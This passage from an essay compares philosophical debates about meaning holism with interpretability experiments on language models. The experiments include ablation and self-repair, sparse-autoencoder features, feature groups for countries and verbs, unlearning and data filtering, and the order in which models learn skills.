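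In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of models while the models processed ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly added to the correct next token's score with how much that score fell when the head was ablated. If the head added 0.5 and the score fell by 0.2, the rest of the model had restored 0.3. Recovery was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the score was higher after the ablation than before.

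Some of the recovery comes from normalisation rather than from another component taking over. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the final list of numbers by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the model divides by less and the remaining components have a larger effect on the scores. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to normalisation, though they consider the figure very rough. They found recovery even after ablating heads in the last layer of one model, where nothing else could have caused it.

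### Heads that hold an answer back

Another part of the recovery comes from components that had been counteracting the ablated one. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies attention head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. When the model reads "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

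In the indirect-object task, the same head lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers are predicting it. Removing the name movers weakens this suppression, which restores some of the score that the head had been subtracting. McDougall and colleagues found that this head and one other suppressing head account for 39% of the self-repair in the task. The backup heads instead attend less to a name that the name movers have copied, so when the name movers are removed, they attend to that name and copy it more.

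Suppression and backup can look the same if researchers ablate only one head. Suppose A adds 2.0 and a suppressing head C responds by subtracting 1.4, for a total of 0.6. Ablating A leaves C with nothing to suppress, so the score falls by 0.6, just as it did when B was the backup.

| Ablated | A with backup B | A with suppressor C |
|---|---|---|
| A only | Falls by 0.6 | Falls by 0.6 |
| B or C only | No change | Rises by 1.4 |
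| Both | Falls by 2.0 | Falls by 0.6 |

B can perform A's function, but C can't. A small loss after one ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model has a second way to produce the behaviour.

### Does a backup switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair doesn't require anything to switch on. The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of its preference for the right verdict. The researchers shifted the activity of these main neurons in steps, from its normal value on a statement towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

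*E* = *a* + *g*λ

Here *E* is the later component's contribution, and *a* and *g* are constants for that component. The setting λ is 1 when the main neurons have their normal activity, −1 when they have the activity from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. Of the 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope. In 52 of these *g* was negative, so they contributed more as the main neurons' signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. A backup that switched on only in an emergency would instead produce a flat line followed by a sudden rise.

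Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the recovery that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. This may be because swapping a neuron's activity, unlike removing a head, needn't reduce the magnitude of the final vector. The experiments covered only one task, and the researchers selected components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of components with negative slopes may not be typical.

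Components also oppose one another in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The size of the correction depends on how much the previous layer added, so weakening that layer also weakens the correction. The pattern develops during training. GPT-2 doesn't have this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

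In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the same three name movers. The gap between the names fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they ablated the name movers but held the backups at their original activity, the gap fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been preserving the behaviour. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of ablating each separately.

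The backups' response also grew as the researchers removed more name movers. This growth and the backups' contribution of 0.57 before the removals both fit a gradual response better than a switch. But since the backups as a group were already supporting "Mary", their contribution can't have risen only because they stopped opposing it.

Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models on continuing repeated sequences. They started from an incomplete circuit and added the heads whose importance grew most after an ablation. In all eight models, this improved the circuit more than adding random heads did, but in three it did no better than adding the next-strongest heads of the kind already in the circuit.

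### What one ablation can't show

If single ablations miss backups, we need a different test for which components belong in a circuit. Wang and colleagues counted a head as part of their circuit if removing it made a difference after they had removed some set of other heads. By this standard, B belongs in the circuit with A, because removing B matters once A is gone. Ablating B in an intact model isn't enough, because it tests only one situation. The molecularists' argument from "bachelor" and "frustrated" had the same weakness.

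If a behaviour stays the same while its causes change, it shows how a meaning could survive changes in what determines it. This helps a holist answer the objection that holism makes meanings unstable, but it also makes local holism harder to test. Suppose researchers ablate a component that a model uses for "koala", and the model's use of "squirrel" stays the same. The two words may be independent, or other components may have compensated. To rule out compensation, the researchers would have to ablate those components too.

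McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an answer lies with the component that normally produces it or with those that would take over if that component were removed. Molecularists face a similar question about an inference that would matter to a word's meaning only if speakers gave up another inference.

Ablation can also make a component look more relevant than it is. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 neurons to zero in a small model that was choosing capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Replacing the neurons' activity with their activity on other questions about capitals changed almost nothing. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, but there was no sign that the signal carried information about any particular capital.

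In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The correct answer is Scar, but the models preferred "Simba" after Yavuz gave 12 neurons the activity they had when the question was only who the main character is. Across similar questions, changing all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried every subset of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had a weak preference for the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the line between weaker and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, but the pattern fits the example of A and B, which suggests that the number of sufficient sets depends on how large a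 change is needed to switch the answer.

### Spread out or copied?

This redundancy may mean that a function is spread over many components, each making a small contribution, as a graded holist might expect. Or the model may contain several copies of a small mechanism. Each copy would then be local, but no single copy would be necessary.

Suppose researchers find two non-overlapping groups of ten components, and each group can produce a behaviour without the other. They could ablate all ten components in one group, then restore them and ablate five from each group. If the groups are separate copies, the behaviour should survive the first test, which leaves one copy intact, but suffer in the second, which damages both. If the function is spread evenly over all twenty components, the two tests should do about the same damage. The researchers would also need to hold any known backups outside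 the groups at their original activity, as Gong and colleagues did, so that these couldn't compensate for the loss.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small seem to duplicate only one step of the indirect-object task, the copying of names by the name movers. Rushing and Nanda report that these backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. They also start copying names in the indirect-object task if they receive the name movers' usual input. The heads that carry out some earlier steps, such as copying information from the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

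Function looks more spread out in Qwen-VL 7B, a model that processes images as well as text. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines 21 heads that push the model's answers towards what it has learned and away from what a picture shows. In 85.5% of the cases where ablating all 21 changed the answer, ablating any one of them alone did not. Ablating single heads still weakened the model's preference, as expected if each head contributes part of the effect. In another model, PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, so how widely the function is spread differs between models.

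Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that function is normally spread out. They found two circuits in GPT-2 that each chose the right indirect object every time, with all other connections set to zero. The circuits had 2,351 connections between them and shared only 96. But when they removed one circuit and kept the rest of the model, including nearly all of the other circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The search favoured circuits whose removal would have this effect. Still, an independent copy should have kept working, so the result counts against separate copies, unless the 96 shared connections were indispensable.

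It is less clear that the model normally uses these circuits. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs through head 10.7, which lowers the score of the right name when the whole model is running. The circuit may still favor "Mary" because "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" more. If so, the circuit shows what the head can do when the other connections are off, but not how the model normally arrives at "Mary".

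## Do features group by subject matter?

Features often correspond to a particular word or subject, as the "Texas" features in Claude did. The attention heads, neurons and whole layers removed in many ablation experiments need not. If features for related things form groups, and changing one group has little effect on the others, then a language model has something like the separability that local holists expect in a vocabulary.

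### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The obvious way to study a layer is to see what activates each neuron, but for years the results discouraged researchers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

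The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If a layer has four neurons and uses a different pair for each feature, it can represent six features, because there are six possible pairs. But each neuron belongs to three pairs, so it responds to three unrelated features. When only neurons 1 and 2 are active, the feature must be the one for that pair, but when all four are active, the features could be those for pairs 1–2 and 3–4 or those for 1–3 and 2–4. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

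A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the list of numbers *x* that makes up the model's activity at one point and rebuilds it as a sum of features:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, *d*₁ is the direction of the first feature and *f*₁ is how active that feature is. Training minimizes the error in the rebuilt list plus a penalty that grows with the total activity *f*₁ + *f*₂ + …. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given token. The full set of features is called the autoencoder's dictionary. Bricken and colleagues made dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for a layer with 512 neurons, and found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

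### Regions for code and mathematics

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether features that are active in the same texts also have similar directions. They studied about 16,000 features from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted how often each pair of features was active in the same block of 256 tokens (a few paragraphs). They then used these counts to sort the features into groups, without looking at the features' directions.

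When the researchers divided the features into two groups, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. When they divided them into three, the prose group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

Next, they sorted the features by direction alone. The two groupings agreed more than chance would predict, by 954 standard deviations. A simple classifier could also predict a feature's group from its direction, scoring 74 standard deviations higher than it did on random directions. The two groupings are clearly related, but these figures don't measure how closely, because with thousands of features even modest agreement can be many standard deviations from chance.

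The groups are also much larger than the clusters local holists have in mind. When the features are divided into three groups, the average group has more than 5,000, whereas the cluster of "force", "mass" and "weight" has three words.

Features can be active in the same paragraphs just because of what the paragraphs are about. Football reports mention penalties and Saturdays, but nobody needs to understand "Saturday" to understand "penalty". Li and colleagues didn't change any features to see what happened to the others, and they say they haven't explained why the groups form.

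Similar directions are a somewhat better reason to expect dependence. If two directions have a similarity of 0.3, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, adding one unit along the first also adds 0.3 along the second. Later components that respond to the second feature may therefore respond a little to the first. But directions also reflect properties unrelated to meaning. Li and colleagues found a clear constant step from countries to capitals (e.g. Austria to Vienna and Switzerland to Bern) only after removing the effects of irrelevant properties such as word length.

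### Replacing China with Nigeria

To find out whether groups affect one another, researchers have to change them. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in Gemma 2 2B, with an autoencoder for each layer, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital city of China is" and linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together from word to word. They discarded any feature active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. The remaining features formed groups, and usually only two or three had much effect on the answer. The main group for China was the same whether the prompt was about its capital or its currency.

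Normally the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. When Deng and colleagues set the China group to zero, the most likely answers became "Madrid" (39%), "Warsaw" and "Rome", which are also capitals. When they removed the capitals group instead, the likely answers included "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai".

They also removed the China group and amplified the Nigeria group while the model processed a question about China's language. The model output "English", the official language of Nigeria. In another test, the prompt asked for the capital of China, and they replaced the "China" group with the "Nigeria" group and the "capital" group with the "language" group. The model again output "English". The table shows how often such changes produced the intended answer.

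| What they replaced | Facts about countries | Translating words | Changing verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country or word | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| What the prompt asked about it | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

For countries, changing only the most influential feature in each group worked less often (83%, 83% and 75%), so the other features in a group contribute too.

The verb tasks included giving a verb's past tense, its opposite or its first letter. Amplifying the group for "sink" in questions about the past tense produced "sought" in one case and "slid" in another, so that group may represent words beginning with "s" rather than anything about sinking. Deng and colleagues also chose the groups by hand, and for countries they picked those whose removal changed the answer as they expected. They then tested the groups on prompts with different wording, so the high success rates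 aren't just a result of that choice. But the results show only that some features form groups like this, not that most do.

Whether a group of features is separable depends on how removing it affects the model's answers to other questions. The next table shows the model's accuracy on those questions after Deng and colleagues removed groups. The model had answered every question correctly before the removals.

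| Groups removed | Other facts about countries | Other translations | Other verb questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and their facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Words and languages | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs and their changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The groups for countries look separable, unlike those for verbs. Local holists would expect removing a group to do the most damage within the same subject. This was true of translation, but removing groups for countries did more harm to translation than to other facts about countries.

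The good results for countries are weaker evidence than they look. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing if it is already zero, and the features for China are probably inactive when the question is about Peru. This does suggest the model can answer questions about Peru without them. But the autoencoder's training favours inactive features, so some of the separation may come from the method. Accuracy also depends only on the final answer, so it misses smaller changes in probability.

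Deng and colleagues' decision to discard the frequently active features matters even more. In preliminary experiments, removing these features from the model made its output incoherent. Some of them may support every subject, much as every word may depend on "and". The groups for China and Peru could then be separable from each other while both depended on the discarded features.

### Different dictionaries, different features

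The autoencoder partly determines which features exist and how many are in a group. One feature in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. For example, a feature for tokens that start with L may become two, one for capital L and one for lowercase l.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a more serious problem. One feature in Gemma 2 2B appears to detect tokens that start with S, but it isn't active on "short". The model can still spell "short" because a separate feature for that word also encodes its first letter. When the researchers removed this information from the "short" feature, ablating it no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

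They call this absorption and trace it to the penalty on activity. Since "short" always starts with S, the word would always activate both a feature for itself and a feature for the letter. The penalty is smaller if the "short" feature represents both the word and its first letter. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four known features. The autoencoder found all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested.

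Absorption could hide the connections that interest molecularists most. Every rose is a flower, so a feature for roses might absorb the feature for flowers. A researcher who saw the flower feature inactive on "rose" might conclude that the model doesn't use "flower" to understand "rose", even though the rose feature contains the information about flowers.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that enlarging a dictionary isn't enough to find a model's true basic features. The paper compares eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one made the smaller one more accurate, so it had been missing information. But features in the larger dictionaries weren't always basic. Another autoencoder, trained on the features'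 directions, broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

They illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, so a blue square activates "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Two dictionaries for the same model could differ in this way over "bachelor". In the smaller one, it might activate "unmarried" and "man", as a molecularist would expect. In the larger one, it might have its own feature and seem not to depend on anything else, as an atomist would expect.

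Splitting can also create groups. A model may represent something like the days of the week as positions on a curve rather than as separate directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that autoencoders cover such a curve with many features that partly duplicate one another, and recommends studying these features together. A tight group of features may therefore be one thing that the autoencoder has divided, rather than several things that depend on one another.

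### Do neurons have one job after all?

Researchers could avoid these problems if neurons were easier to interpret than they once seemed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that they are. Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. Roughly 90% of cases had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

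Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures come from neurons that gradually extend what they respond to. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

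The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It is hard to say whether these weaker responses are part of its job, for much the same reason that it is hard to say which beliefs about bachelors are part of the meaning of "bachelor".

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero for each token, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though some mixed unrelated things. One neuron mostly concerned Colorado but occasionally tornadoes.

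These results come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in error, to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Whether larger models look more local therefore depends on whether one measures the share of neurons needed or the number.

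In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer. The two subjects are unrelated, so the neuron has a single function only in the sense that it promotes a particular word. Ablating it could harm the model's answers about both, just as ablating a shared copying head would.

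Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see which ones a fact depends on. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. This result is closer to what a local holist expects than the groups for code and mathematics are, because it comes from changing the model and not just from observing what is active together. But establishing separability also requires knowing how much the same changes harmed the model's answers about unrelated facts.

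Even if neurons mostly represent one feature each, superposition could occur elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the running sum that connects the layers, where there is more need to save space. The running sum is a list of numbers, and a list of n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If it holds more than n features, some must overlap. Changing a feature for squirrels could then slightly affect features for many unrelated things, and these small effects can add up.

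## Can one body of knowledge be removed without harming the rest?

If a language model's knowledge is separable by subject, researchers should be able to delete everything it has learned about squirrels without changing how it handles "koala" and "Australia". This tests separability more directly than switching off features while the model reads a prompt, because deleting knowledge changes the weights and so affects every text the model processes afterwards. Researchers can then compare the damage to subjects near the deleted one with the damage to distant subjects. Equal damage everywhere would suggest something like global holism, while graded holism predicts damage that decreases with distance.

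A deletion that seems to work has three possible explanations. The knowledge may already have been separate from the rest in an ordinary model, special training may have separated it, or the model may still contain the knowledge but no longer produce it in its outputs.

### Where does a model keep a single fact?

Researchers began with single facts, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) looked for with a method called causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. When researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", the probability drops to 0.1%. They then restore the original activity at one position, in a few neighbouring layers. If "Seattle" becomes much more likely again,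 that activity carried information about where the Space Needle is.

The 2022 paper also tried to change what models believed. Simply training GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on a false statement made it give the false answer every time, but it then got nearly 90% of questions about similar subjects wrong. For example, a model trained to say that Paris is in Italy might say the same of Marseille. The paper's own method, which edits the neuron weights in one layer, worked better on reworded questions and caused fewer errors about similar subjects. However, such edits often fail to change the model's answers about what follows from the new fact.

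Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found almost no connection between where tracing located a fact and where editing it worked best. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits succeeded almost completely in every layer they tried except the last, even though tracing placed the facts in many different layers.

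This may be because each layer adds to a running sum. A large enough addition from one layer can outweigh another layer's contribution, so an edit can change the answer without altering whatever produced the old one. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, or that the edit removed anything from the model.

### Leaving a subject out of the training text

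The surest way to produce a model that lacks a subject is to leave that subject out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that someone could misuse. Their strictest filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178.

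On one test of the removed subject, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about what guessing would give. On a second test it fell from 43.0% to 35.4%. The average over four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%, and with a more selective filter it rose to 57.9%. These averages would hardly show damage to neighbouring subjects, though, because only four of the 57 topics in the broadest test concern biology, genetics or viruses.

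The filtered models could still answer questions about the removed subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could evidently make some use of sentences stating facts they had never learned. A molecularist would expect this, since she thinks people can understand a word without knowing most facts about what it refers to. But picking an answer out of a passage may not take much understanding.

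Filtering tests whether a model needs biology to learn everything else, but it doesn't reveal how an ordinary model stores biology. Needing biology in this way is closer to dependence in Dummett's sense. A filtered model resembles his speaker whose whole language is a fragment of German.

Some of the harm that filtering does to other subjects is unrelated to how subjects depend on one another. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did and harmed other abilities less, presumably because a document about medicine also contains much that is useful elsewhere. Filtering worked best on their largest models, which were about a hundred times the size of the smallest. With filtering, learning medicine took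 these models about 7,000 times as much computing power.

### Giving a subject its own weights

Researchers can also confine what a model learns about a subject to weights they can later delete. In ordinary training, learning from any text can change any weight, but in *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) chose which weights could change when the model trained on particular words.

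In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million weights to predict "California" through a single number in the running sum. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had done this only for "California". These words form what looks like the kind of cluster a local holist expects, but the result shows only that the model represents them in similar ways, not that its use of "Oregon" depends on its use of "California".

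They then tried to remove knowledge of viruses from a model with 700 million weights. They confined learning from 20 tokens, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "cell", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. The deletion raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 1.94 on general text but only 1.69 on text about viruses. The expected difference appeared only after brief further training on both kinds of text, which left the loss 0.03 above its original level on general text and 0.18 above it on text about viruses. The rest of the model had evidently come to depend on the deleted neurons, but the further training removed most of that dependence.

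Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and measured the damage at three distances from the removed subject. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Training on biology articles adjusted only the reserved weights. They also trained the model on some of the other articles with those weights switched off, so that it learned to work without them. They then set the reserved weights to zero.

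They compared this model with two others they trained on filtered text. The table expresses each loss of ability as a share of computing power. A figure of 38% means an ordinary model could have done equally well on those articles with 38% less training. A negative figure means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| What the researchers did | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
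|---|---|---|---|
| Left out biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Left out biology and the three neighbouring subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Confined biology to reserved weights, then deleted them | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The 7% in the first row is the clearest evidence that subjects depend on one another, because this model saw every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment but was still worse at them without biology. The researchers kept the total amount of training the same, so the model spent more time on the remaining articles and was better at culture, geography and history. In the second row, the researchers also left out the neighbouring subjects, so the 67% isn't evidence of dependence. In the third row, the damage clearly decreases with distance from biology. But articles on medicine contain a lot of biology, so some of the 38% may be lost knowledge of biology itself.

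The confined model was also poor at biology before the researchers deleted anything. An ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less training. When the researchers let biology articles adjust some of the shared weights as well, an ordinary model could have matched the new model with only 30% less training, but deleting the reserved weights then removed 88% of the subject instead of 99%. This suggests that models normally learn biology partly by adjusting weights that also serve other subjects. However, the looser version had four times as many reserved neurons, so the stricter one may have been worse at biology simply because it had too few.

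When some of a model's weights are reserved for a subject, knowledge of that subject tends to be stored in them. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved some weights for Spanish. Even when they left up to 40% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, so that training on those stories could adjust any weight, the rest of the model learned only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 0.5–2% of them. The separation was weaker in smaller models. Two languages with largely different words are probably easier to separate than biology and medicine.

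### Memorised passages and general skills

These experiments show that training can separate subjects to some extent, but they don't show that ordinary models already do so. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a division in an ordinary model, OLMo-2, with 7 billion weights, but they divided it by how widely it uses its weights rather than by subject.

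Their method depends on how the model's loss changes when its weights move slightly in some direction. If many texts rely on a direction, the average loss across texts curves steeply upwards along it. If a direction serves only one memorised passage, moving along it may ruin the model's recall of that passage but hardly changes the average. The researchers therefore ranked directions by average curvature and removed the flattest from neurons in three late layers.

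Before the change, the model could recite nearly all of a set of passages it had memorised from its training text. Afterwards it could recite 3.4% of them exactly. The next table shows how much of its original performance it kept on different kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts from memory | 74–86% |
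| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model still followed the right steps and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The model mostly retained facts about common relations, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives, one of the rarest relations, fell by 78%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

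The results form a gradual scale, and common facts survive along with logic. This fits Quine's view that logic is only more central than our other beliefs. It fits less well with the reading a molecularist might prefer, in which the surviving logic fixes meaning and the lost facts are beliefs that merely use it. The experiment also gives little support to the idea that knowledge can be separated by subject, because the model's losses were scattered over companies, arithmetic and famous quotations.

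Deng and colleagues' feature groups for China and Nigeria remain better evidence that an ordinary model keeps some subjects apart, although the groups covered only narrow sets of facts.

### Has the knowledge gone?

Researchers have developed many methods of unlearning, which means trying to remove a subject from a model that has already learned it. They usually train the model further to make it do badly on that subject, but it may still have the knowledge even if it fails every question afterwards.

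Unlearning can leave knowledge in a model, and one sign of this is how quickly the model relearns it. Shilov and colleagues applied a well-known unlearning method to a model trained on all of Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it needed to regain its ordinary ability. It needed about 13 million tokens. The models that had never seen biology articles needed 85 to 92 million, and the model with the deleted weights needed 92 million. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the first model should have needed about as much text as the others.

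O'Brien and colleagues found more direct evidence. In models that had learned the subject and then been treated to suppress it, the knowledge could return without being taught again, so it must still have been there, whereas in the filtered models it didn't return.

A model may also unlearn particular wordings. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, tested eight unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Unlearning hurt performance much more on the original test questions than on new questions about closely related topics, or even on differently worded questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress phrasings and leave most of the underlying knowledge in place. Some of the gap may instead arise because topics counted as related can share only a word, such as "mole" in chemistry and zoology.

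Suppressing knowledge without removing it can make that knowledge look more separable than it is. If a method only stops a model from answering questions about a subject, the model keeps its knowledge of neighbouring subjects because it still has its knowledge of the original one. So the methods that seem to do the least harm to neighbouring knowledge may also remove the least of what they target.

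### Does the damage fade with distance?

The same study has the most detailed measurements of damage at different distances. For each of 584 biology topics, Rinberg and colleagues collected the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles. For the influenza B virus, the nearest articles include the one on influenza in general. Articles on other respiratory viruses are farther away, followed by those on general topics such as DNA sequencing. Beyond about the 500th place, the articles are unrelated, such as lists of films. They wrote roughly 353,000 questions from these articles and compared each model's accuracy before and after unlearning.

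All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the removed topics and less on more distant ones, as graded holism predicts. But accuracy also fell noticeably on distant topics. With one method, the loss shrank smoothly with distance, while two others caused large losses at every distance.

The pattern may come from the unlearning methods rather than from how the model organises its knowledge. Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test with one method on four families of models, with 7 to 34 billion weights, and with a second method on two of those families. Each method produced nearly the same curve every time, and the researchers conclude that the curve depends mainly on the method. An unlearning method may suppress two topics together just because they often occur in the same texts. But all these models learned from similar text, so they may organise their knowledge in similar ways, and the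 curves could partly reflect that.

Their measure of distance has the same limitation, since two Wikipedia articles can be similar just because they share many words. The study also tests only the removal of biology, and only by methods applied after training. A similar curve for models trained on filtered text would be more informative, because those models never learned the subject and so can't still contain it in suppressed form.

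A test of local holism would require removing what a model knows about a single word, and none of these experiments does that. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with every sentence about koalas removed, then compare how well the two models use "kangaroo", "eucalyptus" and equally common unrelated words.

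## Do models learn some things before others that depend on them?

Small or separable clusters would satisfy a local holist, but Dummett also wanted the dependence between clusters to run one way, as when understanding talk of vindictive people requires understanding talk of vindictive acts. This kind of dependence could show up in the order of learning, because nobody can master something before mastering what it requires. Developers of some language models save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and researchers can test each one to see what the model could do by then.

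### Which skills come first?

In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, each from different random starting weights. After every 100 training steps, they gave each copy 96 tests of whether it assigned a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one. All the copies eventually beat chance on 64 of the tests, and they learned these in a similar order. The average correlation between two copies' orders was 0.74, where 1 means the same order.

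They also compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children. The children first produced simple sentences, then questions, then relative clauses such as "the boy that I saw". 46 of the 48 models learned subject-verb agreement in these three structures in the same order. But the models seemed to handle relative clauses by just matching the verb to a nearby noun, and they failed when this gave the wrong answer. The parallel with children is even weaker for single words. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that the order in which models learned words didn't improve predictions of when children learn them, once the predictions accounted for each word's frequency, concreteness and word class.

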